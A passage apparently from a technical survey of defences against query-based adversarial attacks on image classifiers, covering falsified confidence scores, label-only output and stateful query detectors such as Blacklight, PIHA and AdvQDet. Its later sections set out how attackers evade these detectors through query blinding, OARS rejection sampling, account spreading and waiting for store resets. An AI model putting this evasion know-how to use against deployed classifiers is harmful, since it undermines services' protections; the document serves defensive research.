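|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 98.97% | 98.03% |
| Input noise 0.01 | 80.52% | 66.49% | 41.47% |
| Noise on logits | 64.09% | 38.83% | 47.70% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 47.31% | 21.06% | 25.11% |
| AAA-sine | 43.41% | 32.09% | 38.08% |
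| GCD | 30.71% | 14.53% | 28.12% |

Its lead isn't universal. On ViT-B/16, ordinary Square succeeded on 33.83% of images with GCD and on 26.74% with AAA-sine.

Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging and direction switching on ViT-B/16 and reported the success rate of the better one against each defence: 30.12% for GCD, 36.19% for RLS and 40.53% for AAA. Against GCD, both adaptations did worse than the ordinary attack. GCD is deterministic, so averaging repeated readings doesn't help, and it has no regular peaks and dips for a switching attacker to exploit. An attacker can always choose not to adapt, so GCD's worst result in these tests is the ordinary attack's 33.83%. That reduces its lead over RLS from 6 points to about 2, which could be chance in a test of 1,000 images.

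The mechanism also works less well than the formula suggests. Opposite gradients would be 180° apart, but during Square attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the displayed and true gradients was only about 25° to 28°, so the displayed gradient still pointed largely the right way. According to Javeri and colleagues' theorem, an angle of 28° makes a random search with very small steps misjudge at least 16% of its changes. That seems too little to explain a drop in Square's success from 99% to 31%, so something else probably contributes.

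An attacker can't undo GCD with a simple formula, as they can with DLD, because the distortion depends on gradients that only the defender has. A good surrogate might supply a rough copy of those gradients, but Javeri and colleagues did not test that. However, GCD requires the defender to have access to the inside of the model, and it makes each classification take about 15% longer. AAA slows classification by about as much, from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds per image on a WideResNet-28, but it needs only the logits. RLS and DLD add almost no time.

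### The first hundred queries

False scores can't stop an attack that succeeds before the scores matter, for example when Square's opening stripes are enough to change the label. The query averages suggest that most successes against these defences come very early. Square's 30.71% success against GCD on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average. An average that low means at most about a ninth of those successes took more than 100 queries, so at least 27% of all the images were successfully attacked within 100. The same reasoning gives at least 31% for AAA-sine and 42% for RLS with its wider range, both on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

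In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, AAA-linear raised accuracy under attack by 53 points at 2,500 queries but by only 11 points at 100. These defences mainly protect images that take many queries to attack, so they help least against attackers who can make the fewest queries. The gain at 100 queries was larger on CIFAR-10, at 42 points.

### What honest users lose

Some users need the scores as well as the label. Dashtbani and colleagues mention doctors who should act only on confident answers, and systems that detect unfamiliar inputs by the small gap between the top two scores.

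Expected calibration error is the usual measure of whether confidence scores are trustworthy. To calculate it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If a model is 80% confident on a group of images, it should be right on 80% of them. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AAA-sine lowered this error from 2.7% to 2.2%, while RLS raised it to between 4.0% and 4.5%. Input noise of 0.02 also raised it to 4.5%.

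Individual confidence scores can be wrong even when the calibration error is low, as AAA-linear shows. In a ten-class model, a margin of 5 means that the top class has a probability of at least 94%, and a margin of 1 means at most 73%. AAA-linear is designed to swap these two margins, so where it reaches its target, users see high confidence for an image the model was unsure about and lower confidence for one it classified clearly. The average calibration error can still be low because, in the higher margin intervals, the top class has a probability of nearly 98% or more regardless of what the defence does there.

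DLD can shift the margin by up to $\tau$, which at $\tau = 6$ can change the odds between the top two classes by a factor of about 400. It can return a true margin of 5 as 0.30, making an almost certain answer look like a near tie.

For 1,000 ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues summed the absolute changes each defence made to an image's probabilities, which can total at most 2. The average was 0.11 for input noise of 0.01, 0.26 for noise on the logits, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for RLS and 0.58 for GCD. GCD was supposed to keep the total within 0.5, but individual images reached 1.25, presumably because the service rescales the probabilities and corrects the label after the optimisation. GCD distorted the scores most and also gave the strongest protection in their CIFAR-10 tests.

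### Returning the label alone

A service that returns false scores could instead return no scores. An attacker would then have to use a decision-based attack, which usually needs far more queries.

Chen and colleagues provide a useful comparison, although they intended it to show that label-only attacks are a minor threat. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries. The table compares accuracy under RamBo with accuracy under Square.

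| ℓ2 budget | RamBo, labels only | Square, true scores | Square, AAA-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.8% | 18.8% | 92.6% |
| 1.0 | 94.7% | 2.2% | 90.0% |
| 1.5 | 94.1% | 0.3% | 82.4% |
| 2.0 | 69.5% | 0.0% | 73.0% |
| 2.5 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 63.5% |

Up to a budget of 1.5, hiding the scores protected the network better than falsifying them. AAA scores higher at 2.0 and 2.5 only because the last column leaves out RamBo. AAA doesn't change the labels, so RamBo works just as well against it and would reduce its accuracy to about 10% at a budget of 2.5. The same holds for RLS, DLD and GCD. Anyone who receives false scores from a defence that preserves labels also receives the true label, so such a defence can never be safer against the best available attack than a service that returns only the label.

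These figures probably overstate how well label-only output protects a model, because they come from a single attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of random noise, RayS, another label-only attack, did more damage than the score-based attacks. Hiding the scores also doesn't protect images that are misclassified after the first few large changes, since an attacker can send the Square attack's stripes and read the label.

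False scores therefore make sense only where users need a confidence score and can tolerate errors in it. AAA-sine suits that case best if average calibration matters most, but an attacker with a few thousand queries can remove much of its protection by switching direction. Where people act on the confidence score for a single image, as in the medical example, a false score could do more harm than no score.

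## Detecting attacks from single queries and from query history

The defences described so far answer every query but make the answers less useful to an attacker. A detector instead decides whether to answer a query at all. It can examine each input by itself, or compare it with earlier queries to find the run of near-identical images that a query attack produces.

### Judging each input by itself

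Feature squeezing is one of the simplest detectors. The service classifies every image twice, once as received and once after rounding its colour values or smoothing it. As Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021) explain in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, the service adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and treats the image as an attack if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a clean photograph gets 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", and its rounded copy gets 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The total difference is 0.06. An adversarial version might get 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05. Rounding removes most of the attacker's change, so its rounded copy might get 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The total difference is then 0.70, and a threshold between the two totals would flag only the adversarial image.

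Other detectors test how close the input lies to the class boundary. An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes produces an image just past the boundary, while most ordinary photographs lie further from it. The service can add a little noise to several copies of the image and refuse it if their labels disagree. But legitimate images that are hard for the model to classify also lie near a boundary, so the service will refuse some of them.

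Kherchouche and colleagues' detector relies on the statistics of natural photographs. It subtracts the average of the surrounding 7-by-7 patch from each pixel, then divides the result by the patch's standard deviation. In a clean photograph the results form a bell-shaped histogram, which adversarial changes distort. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images, uses 18 numbers that describe these distortions to decide whether an image is suspicious. The service then removes noise from suspicious images and classifies them instead of refusing them.

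In tests described as black-box, the complete system classified 92.8% to 98.3% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. But the attackers built their images on substitute networks without using the defended system's answers, so the tests give little evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker who can see which images get through and adjust the next one.

### Fooling the detector and the classifier together

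To an attacker, the detector and the classifier are a single function. If $s(\hat{x})$ is the detector's suspicion score, $\tau$ its threshold and $L$ the margin loss, the attacker needs an image within the perturbation budget for which

$$\max\big(L(\hat{x}),\; s(\hat{x}) - \tau\big) < 0.$$

The classifier then misclassifies the image and the detector does not flag it. Any search method that can lower $L$ can in principle lower this maximum instead.

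To evade feature squeezing, the attacker needs a change that survives the rounding, so that the original and rounded images get the same wrong answer. Square Attack's large changes often survive it. To evade a boundary test, the attacker continues after the label has changed until a little noise no longer flips it, for example until the margin loss is −2 instead of −0.1.

The attacker doesn't need to see the suspicion score, because a label-only attack can treat a refusal like the correct label, as a sign that the last step went too far. The only new requirement is a starting image that the detector accepts, such as an ordinary picture of another class. The attack takes more queries with the detector in place, and it may fail if few adversarial examples within the perturbation budget escape detection.

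*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposes using query history because single-input detectors have a poor record. Two of its three authors, Carlini and Wagner, had bypassed ten such detectors in 2017. False alarms are also a problem, and the paper mentions earlier detection work that accepted a false positive rate of about 5%.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection looks for the process of making an adversarial example instead of the finished product. It has four main parts:

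- a feature extractor, which turns each image into a short description;
- a store of the descriptions of earlier queries;
- a measure of similarity between descriptions, with a threshold above which two queries collide;
- a response to collisions, such as refusing the query or banning the account.

Detection from query history depends on attackers sending images that are far more alike than those ordinary users send. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Blacklight* for eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier. The average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

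A detector that relies on query history can't recognise a transfer attack, because the attacker sends a single finished image and there are no earlier queries to compare it with. It can still hinder an attacker who uses a surrogate model to guide a series of queries.

### The 2019 detector: a learned encoder and a store for each account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector describes each image with 256 numbers, which a small neural network called a similarity encoder computes. Comparing the pixels directly would be easy to evade, because rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes many pixel values at once. The encoder learns to ignore such changes. During training it receives pairs of similar images, $x_i$ and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy $x_p$, and pairs of different ones, $x_j$ and $x_n$. It minimises

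$$\|E(x_i) - E(x_p)\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\; m^2 - \|E(x_j) - E(x_n)\|_2^2\big),$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of 256 numbers. The first term pulls the similar pair together, and the second pushes the different pair apart until they are at least $m$ from each other.

The service keeps a separate store for each account. For each new query, the service finds the 50 nearest stored queries and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its store. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if one user sent them all in random order.

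Using 50 neighbours is a compromise. More neighbours allow a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, which forces attackers to spread their queries further apart, but this benefit levels off at about 50. More neighbours also let the attacker make more queries undetected, because the detector can't flag any until it has stored that many images, in this case 50.

The developers tested two label-only, targeted attacks that made no attempt to avoid detection. NES succeeded on every image after 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections. Boundary Attack also always succeeded, with 14,720 queries and 288 detections. Both attacks triggered about one detection for every 51 queries, so the detector raised the alarm almost every time it could. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, by Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), states that a detector with $k$ neighbours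 and a store that empties after each alarm can flag at most one query in $k+1$.

An attacker can therefore continue despite the detector, but loses an account with each alarm. An attack that takes thousands of queries uses up many accounts, while one that takes 50 finishes without losing any. Square Attack's successes on an undefended ResNet-50 take a median of 11 queries, so at least half of them would come before the detector made its first comparison.

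Storing queries takes little space, but searching them is harder. An account that sends 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the most that Google's service then allowed, fills about 5.5 gigabytes. When Li and colleagues put a million CIFAR-10 queries into one shared store, each new query took about 12 seconds to check, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify. With a separate store for each account, an attacker with enough accounts can continue after each ban, and in their tests the attacks then succeeded as often as without the detector.

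### Blacklight: hashing small pieces of the image

Blacklight makes a shared store practical by turning the search for similar images into a search for identical pieces. It first rounds every colour value coarsely:

$$Q(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{(x + r) \bmod 255}{50} \right\rfloor.$$

The secret random image $r$ shifts the rounding thresholds by a different amount for each value, so an attacker can't easily work out where they are. The classifier still receives the original image, so the rounding doesn't affect accuracy.

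Blacklight then writes the rounded values in one row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A cryptographic hash function turns the contents of each window into a random-looking number, called a hash. Identical windows always give the same hash, but changing even one rounded value gives a very different one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and so yields 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest as the image's fingerprint.

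If a new fingerprint shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any stored one, the service refuses the query. It doesn't ban the account, so a legitimate user loses only one answer to a false alarm. To find matches, Blacklight looks up each of the 50 hashes in an index, which takes about the same time however many fingerprints are stored.

As a small example, consider images with only eight values, with no secret shift, windows of three values and only the three largest hashes kept. The toy hash of a window is the remainder after its three digits, read as one number, are multiplied by 37 and divided by 101. The original image has the values 12, 60, 130, 140, 210, 220, 90 and 30, which round to 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1 and 0. Its first window, 012, gives 12 × 37 = 444, so its hash is 40.

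| Image | Rounded values | Hashes of the six windows | Fingerprint | Shared with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0 | 40, 70, 6, 39, 56, 20 | 70, 56, 40 | – |
| Every value moved by 2 to 4 units | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0 | 40, 70, 6, 39, 56, 20 | 70, 56, 40 | 3 of 3 |
| Fourth value raised from 140 to 152 | 0 1 2 3 4 4 1 0 | 40, 6, 73, 2, 56, 20 | 73, 56, 40 | 2 of 3 |
| Unrelated image | 4 3 3 1 0 0 2 4 | 63, 26, 57, 64, 74, 80 | 80, 74, 64 | 0 of 3 |

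In the second row, the attacker changed every value but none crossed a threshold, so the fingerprint is the same. In the third row, one value crossed a threshold and changed the three windows that contain it, but two of the three largest hashes are unchanged. Both images share more than half of the original's fingerprint, so Blacklight would reject them.

Keeping the largest hashes amounts to taking a random sample, but the same sample each time. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Blacklight*, prove an upper bound on the probability of a collision between two images when $D$ of their $N$ hashes differ:

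$$P(\text{collision}) \leq \sum_{k=26}^{50} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{50-k}}{\binom{N}{50}}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the bound is above 99% when 30% of the hashes differ, about 44% when half differ and about 0.1% when 70% differ. The measured rates are close to these bounds.

### How quickly Blacklight reacts

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with eight targeted attacks, each allowed 100,000 queries. The attackers didn't know about the detector and kept sending queries even after some were refused. The table gives averages for five of the attacks. ECO is a score-based attack that searches over a fixed set of changes instead of estimating a gradient.

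| Attack | CIFAR-10: queries needed without Blacklight | Queries to detection | Share of queries detected | ImageNet: queries needed without Blacklight | Queries to detection | Share of queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 12,621 | 2 | 98.3% | 11,201 | 2 | 99.4% |
| ECO | 16,887 | 2 | 99.4% | 11,304 | 2 | 99.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% | 12,402 | 7 | 98.7% |
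| SurFree | 1,396 | 8 | 96.8% | 8,783 | 7 | 97.6% |
| Boundary Attack | 6,082 | 25 | 64.4% | 67,356 | 42 | 95.1% |

Blacklight detected every attack, and no attack succeeded once the service refused colliding queries. These attackers did not try to avoid collisions. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) studies attackers who do.

The differences in speed depend on how far apart each attack's queries are. NES adds noise of about a quarter of a brightness level, which pushes roughly one value in 250 over a threshold. More than 90% of the 20-value windows then keep their hash, so the second query already collides with the first. HopSkipJump begins with a binary search between two different pictures, so the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier one halves at every step. After about six halvings, the distance is small enough for a collision. Boundary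 Attack takes larger steps at first, and its queries start to collide only when it closes in on the original image.

Square Attack was not among the eight, but its queries should also collide quickly. Its first squares cover about 5% of the image, so two successive queries on ImageNet share at least 93% of their windows. However, the stripes it starts with push about a quarter of all values over a threshold. This changes almost every window, so the striped image doesn't collide even with the original. If the stripes alone fool the classifier, as they did in at least half of Square's successes on VGG-16, the attack succeeds before any of its queries collide.

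The 2020 version of the paper includes a test relevant to such short attacks. Li and colleagues recorded full attacks and kept only a few evenly spaced queries from each. With 50 queries kept, Blacklight flagged at least one query in every recording of four attacks and in 89% of Boundary Attack recordings. With ten kept, it still detected all ECO recordings and 95% of score-based NES recordings, but only 48% for Boundary Attack and 31% for label-only NES. They also ran white-box attacks, counting each step as a query. Blacklight detected all attacks of one kind, which averaged 6.3 queries, and 81% of another, which averaged 3.1.

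These results are encouraging for the defender, but a subset of the queries recorded from a many-query attack may not resemble the queries of an attack that needs only a few. A detected attack can also still succeed if the defence flags an earlier query but the final one, which contains the adversarial example, doesn't collide with any before it.

### False alarms and running costs

On the test images of all four datasets in the study, Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1%. Li and colleagues then tried collections in which similar images are more common:

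| Images | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million ImageNet training images | 0.37% |
| 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words | 0.37% on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail" |
| Video frames of celebrities' faces | 1.74% |

The false-alarm tests on Flickr photographs and video frames excluded exact duplicates, which Blacklight would always flag. Of the 587,137 video frames, 33,227 were duplicates, and counting these as false alarms would raise the rate from 1.74% to about 7.3%. Excluding them is defensible because a service could answer an exact repeat with the stored result of the first query, which would tell an attacker nothing new.

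A fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million of them need about 2 gigabytes. With a million fingerprints stored, each CIFAR-10 query took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check, compared with 50 milliseconds to classify. Almost all of the checking time is spent computing hashes. On a graphics processor, the time fell to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for the much larger ImageNet pictures.

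### Waiting for the store to empty

A service can't keep fingerprints forever, and Li and colleagues suggest emptying the store every day or two. An attacker can therefore stop at the first refusal and continue after the next reset. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump was the fastest attack to succeed this way. It needed 1,125 queries spread over 1,092 resets, which would take about three years at one reset a day. Score-based NES needed 11,471 resets, or 31 years.

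The three-year figure depends more on the attack than on Blacklight. HopSkipJump got barely more than one answer per reset, so the wait in days is roughly the number of queries the attack needs. At one query a day, half of the successful untargeted Square Attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 would take less than two weeks. Queries about different pictures don't collide, so an attacker with 1,000 pictures could query each one once a day and wait no longer than an attacker with a single picture.

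### PIHA: a perceptual hash

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) introduces a perceptual hash designed to detect query attacks. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike, so one code can describe the whole image. Blacklight has to cut the image into thousands of pieces because it uses a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when its input changes slightly.

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe the steps of PIHA in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. PIHA first blurs the image slightly, which weakens fine-grained noise. It then discards brightness and colour strength and keeps only the hue, which is each colour's position on the colour wheel. Next, it sums the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, where random changes partly cancel out. Finally, it compares each block's sum with those of its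 neighbours and writes a 1 for each neighbour whose sum is at least as large and a 0 for the others. For example, if a block's sum is 40 and its eight neighbours have sums of 35, 52, 47, 31, 40, 44, 38 and 60, the code is 01101101.

Small changes do not alter this code unless they reverse the order of two blocks. If noise changes 35 to 37 and 52 to 50, the code remains the same. In this example, the neighbour with exactly 40 is the most sensitive to noise, because the slightest decrease turns its 1 into a 0. The service counts the positions at which two codes differ and treats a small count as a collision.

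A hash that ignores more of the image is harder to disturb but also more likely to give different images the same code. Grey photographs, for instance, have no hue, so PIHA might well give many of them the same code. Li and colleagues saw this problem with dHash, an older perceptual hash, which wrongly flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames when they tried it as a detector.

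### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attack queries through. Hooda and colleagues study how good this trade-off can be for any feature extractor. They assume the attacker starts from a natural image $x$ and sends $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ on each of the image's $d$ values, as in NES.

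Their first model is deliberately simple. The extractor rounds every value to the nearest whole number, and two queries collide only if all their rounded values agree. Natural images are scattered around points with whole-number coordinates, and a false alarm happens when an image strays too far from its own point. They prove that the detection rate $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ and the false positive rate $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ satisfy

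$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \leq 1 - \big(2 - 2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)^d (1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}).$$

The bound is correct but much weaker than it could be. The term with the exponent is the probability that the noise moves every value by more than half a step, although moving a single value is enough to avoid a collision. Using the probability for at least one value gives

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \leq 1 - \Big[1 - \big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta) - 1\big)^d\Big](1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}).$$

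For a CIFAR-10 image with noise of 0.15 rounding steps and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the published bound is nearly 100%, but the corrected bound is about 7%. Exact matching of whole images is therefore very fragile. Blacklight partly avoids this problem because only about half of the hashes have to agree for a collision.

The second theorem covers more general extractors. It assumes that the distance between the features of two images, $H(x_1)$ and $H(x_2)$, is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images themselves. If two queries collide when their features are at most $\tau$ apart, then natural images closer than $\tau/K_U$ always collide. To keep false alarms rare, the defender has to choose a small $\tau$. But a noisy copy further than $\tau/K_L$ from the original never collides with it, so a small $\tau$ also lets attackers escape. Combining the two conditions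 gives

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \leq P\left(\|\delta\|_2 \leq \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right),$$

where $M$ is the average distance between two natural images.

The bound falls when the attacker uses more noise or the defender allows fewer false alarms, and it rises with the ratio $K_U/K_L$. An extractor with a large ratio can improve detection by stretching the differences between natural images and shrinking those that an attacker's noise creates. An extractor that scales all differences equally has a ratio of 1 and is no better than comparing pixels. A large ratio makes good detection possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an extractor that stretches the noise and shrinks the natural differences also has a large ratio and would be useless for detection.

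The theorem rules out almost nothing for realistic attacks. The length of the noise is close to $\beta\sqrt{d}$, so even with a ratio of 1 the bound stays near 100% until the noise is about as long as the average distance between two unrelated photographs. If two such photographs typically differ by 0.3 per colour value on the 0-to-1 scale, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.3 for the bound to fall noticeably, which is six times the usual ℓ∞ budget. The theorem's false positive rate also applies to a single pair of images, and a service that compares each query with a million stored images needs a far lower rate per pair.

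Hooda and colleagues ran more informative experiments. They measured both rates for Blacklight and PIHA at many thresholds, using a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, a set of 32-by-32 pictures. More noise always worsened the trade-off between the two rates. PIHA achieved higher detection rates than Blacklight on TinyImages, but on ImageNet both did poorly once the noise exceeded 0.01.

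Blacklight's window size helps explain its result on ImageNet. If values are evenly spread, noise of 0.01, or 2.55 brightness levels, pushes about 4% of them over a rounding threshold. A window of 20 values then has a 44% chance of staying unchanged, and a window of 50 has a 12% chance. Windows in real photographs probably stay unchanged somewhat more often, because areas of pure black or white leave less room for noise. Shorter windows would make the detector less sensitive to noise, but unrelated images would share more hashes.

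Using more noise to avoid detection also slows the attacker's progress, because Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated with larger noise raised the classifier's loss less. This applies to attacks like NES, but not to Square Attack. Square's queries collide because each one leaves most of the previous image unchanged, which a model based on noise across the whole image doesn't capture.

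## How history-based detectors fare when the attacker adapts

Blacklight and PIHA reject queries that are too similar to stored ones, and both did well against attackers who didn't adapt to them. An attacker who expects such a detector can try to finish before it has any earlier queries to compare, or make the queries different enough that it doesn't match them.

### Attacks that finish in a few queries

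Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, first ran ordinary attacks, stopping each one when it succeeded or when a query collided with an earlier one. Square Attack beat PIHA on 29% of CIFAR-10 images and 28% of ImageNet images, with about 3 queries in both cases, but never beat Blacklight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, found almost the same for PIHA, with success rates of 28% and 30%.

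Wang and colleagues found that Blacklight detects Square at the second query on average, as did Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Query Provenance Analysis*. This is surprising, because Square's opening stripes should change nearly all of the image's hashes. Either more hashes stay the same in real photographs than expected, or the tested software differs from the published description.

History-based detectors cannot stop an image that fools the classifier on the first query. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) saw this with Wang and colleagues' detector, AdvQDet, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Square Attack fooled the classifier on 4.5% of images, always on the first query. Wang and colleagues had reported 0% for the same attack. In their tests, most attacks began by sending the unaltered image, which gave the detector an earlier query to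 match against the first altered one. An attacker does not need to do this, and Blacklight's 0% may also depend on attacks starting this way.

### Disguising the queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner foresaw that attackers would try to hide the similarity between queries, and called this query blinding. The attacker transforms each image before sending it, for example by rotating or shifting it slightly, and uses the answer to estimate what the classifier would have returned for the untransformed image:

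$$r\big(F(b(x))\big) \approx F(x),$$

where $F$ is the classifier, $b$ the random disguise and $r$ the attacker's estimate.

The disguise has to be strong enough to prevent a collision, but the attacker still has to be able to tell from the answer whether a tiny change helped. These aims conflict because a random disguise can hide the effect of a small change, just as a service's own random noise does.

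In Feng and colleagues' tests, five of the six attacks stayed below 5% success with query blinding. The sixth, Square, succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 images against Blacklight and 25% of ImageNet images. It needed only 2 queries on average, so query blinding helped the first altered image avoid detection but did not make a longer search possible.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also found that query blinding mostly fails, with average success rates of just under 8% against both Blacklight and PIHA. But their results for individual attacks differ from those of Feng and colleagues. Against Blacklight on a set of celebrity faces, Li, Zhang and colleagues measured a 96% success rate for a disguised Boundary Attack, while Feng and colleagues measured 0%. Feng and colleagues ended each attack at the first refusal, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues apparently let attacks continue, which could explain the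 difference.

A disguise can also make an otherwise successful attack fail. Feng and colleagues tested IIoT-SDA, a detector for malware on industrial devices, which arranges a program's bytes in a grid and compares it with the 11 most similar earlier queries from the same account. SurFree evaded the detector in 91% of cases without a disguise but in none with one, presumably because rotating a grid of program bytes destroys most of the patterns the classifier uses.

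### What a refusal gives away

An attacker can infer from a refusal that the last query was too similar to an earlier one, and from an ordinary answer that it was not. Feng and colleagues use this in an attack strategy called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). The attacker uses early queries to estimate how far apart queries must be, then adjusts the search to keep them about that far apart. If the service still refuses a query, the attacker replaces it with another random one. The attacker does not need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one at all.

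They added OARS to six existing attacks and tested them against four detectors. Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries per image, and the detectors ran throughout. The table gives success rates and average query counts for the two detectors that share one store among all users. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA were targeted attacks, which are harder, and the others were untargeted.

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet |
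|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% / 1,540 | 83% / 1,646 | 100% / 10,551 | 92% / 8,578 |
| Square | 93% / 218 | 99% / 191 | 84% / 173 | 87% / 203 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% / 1,615 | 76% / 2,811 | 50% / 27,620 | 91% / 29,998 |
| QEBA | 98% / 1,294 | 95% / 1,384 | 50% / 37,924 | 96% / 22,947 |
| SurFree | 81% / 145 | 67% / 155 | 93% / 1,006 | 100% / 1,892 |
| Boundary Attack | 98% / 3,302 | 90% / 915 | 38% / 4,262 | 46% / 1,278 |

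Without OARS, every figure in the two Blacklight columns was 0%. Each test used only 100 images, but a repeat with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave similar results, from 83% for SurFree to 99% for Boundary Attack.

The attacker had to learn more about the detector for some attacks than for others. SurFree reached a 79% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 just by replacing refused queries. NES sends many noisy copies of the same image, and nearly all of them collide if the noise is too weak, so its success rate stayed at 0% until the attacker had also learned the right distance.

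The strategy uses extra queries, which matters when the attacker has few. In Wang and colleagues' tests on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Square needed 17 queries on average without OARS and 184 with it. On ImageNet the averages were 108 and 841. Most of the 218 queries that Square needed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 were therefore probably spent adapting to the detector rather than fooling the classifier. An attacker limited to 100 queries would often run out before the attack succeeded, though it's impossible to tell how often from averages alone.

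IIoT-SDA was already weak against ordinary attacks, since Square had beaten it in 57% of cases. Square, HopSkipJump and QEBA all reached 100% when combined with OARS, while Boundary Attack reached only 30%. These tests allowed larger changes than is usual for images, and a limit on the size of a change doesn't guarantee that an altered program still runs. Rashid and Such (2023) report better results for their own malware detector, *MalProtect*. A query attack evaded earlier history-based detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but MalProtect at most about 18% of the time. Their work came out before OARS, so this figure is weak evidence of how MalProtect would fare against an attacker who learns from refusals.

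Feng and colleagues found that an attacker can beat Chen, Carlini and Wagner's 2019 detector, which bans accounts, by running an ordinary attack across several accounts. The attacker first works out that the service compares queries only within an account. All six attacks succeeded on 98–100% of CIFAR-10 images with fewer than 25 accounts. Square needed two accounts and 67 queries on average, and about 50 of those queries were used to identify the detector.

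### Repairs that did not help

Feng and colleagues tried making Blacklight stricter. Its false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small pictures, but every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images. OARS measures the new limit in the same way as the old one, so the attackers could space their queries further apart to match.

Changing how Blacklight cuts up and rounds the image, while holding false positives at 0.2%, left every attack with a success rate of at least 80%. Replacing its hash with either of two widely used perceptual hashes left NES with success rates of 99% and 96%. Running Blacklight and PIHA together did a little better on CIFAR-10, where the six attacks succeeded on 63–95% of images, but a service that rejects every query flagged by either detector also gets the false alarms of both. An attacker can also look for the combination's detection limit,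 just as with a single detector.

The problem also affects text. Blacklight cut the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, from 100% to 0% on 100 test texts. A rough version of OARS for text raised it to 78%. That version changed a fifth of the words on average, which is a lot for an attack that is supposed to preserve meaning.

A service could also hide its refusals by returning a random label or noisy scores. Feng and colleagues expect attackers to recognise random answers by their statistics. They also point out that a random label can itself be the misclassification the attacker wants, even when the picture is unaltered.

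*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) finds that, against attackers who see only labels, defences that change their responses during an attack are an essential complement to a more robust model. Adaptive attacks can get round these defences, however, so the defences have to adapt as well. The detectors that followed OARS were designed to do better, either by recognising similar images more reliably or by looking at whole sequences of queries.

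### Recognising the same picture: AdvQDet

OARS works only if some distance between queries is both large enough to avoid a collision and small enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues tried to eliminate that range. AdvQDet describes each image with CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions, which they tuned further so that altered copies of one picture get nearly identical descriptions. For two copies $a$ and $b$ of a picture, the tuning minimises

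$$\ell(a,b) = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(a,k)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two descriptions, $k$ runs over the images in the training batch and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when $b$ is much more similar to $a$ than the other images are. Half of the weight goes to copies with ordinary alterations, such as crops, and half to copies that a white-box attack has also perturbed.

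If a new query is too similar to any stored one, the service returns the stored answer instead of refusing. The attacker then learns nothing about the effect of the latest change.

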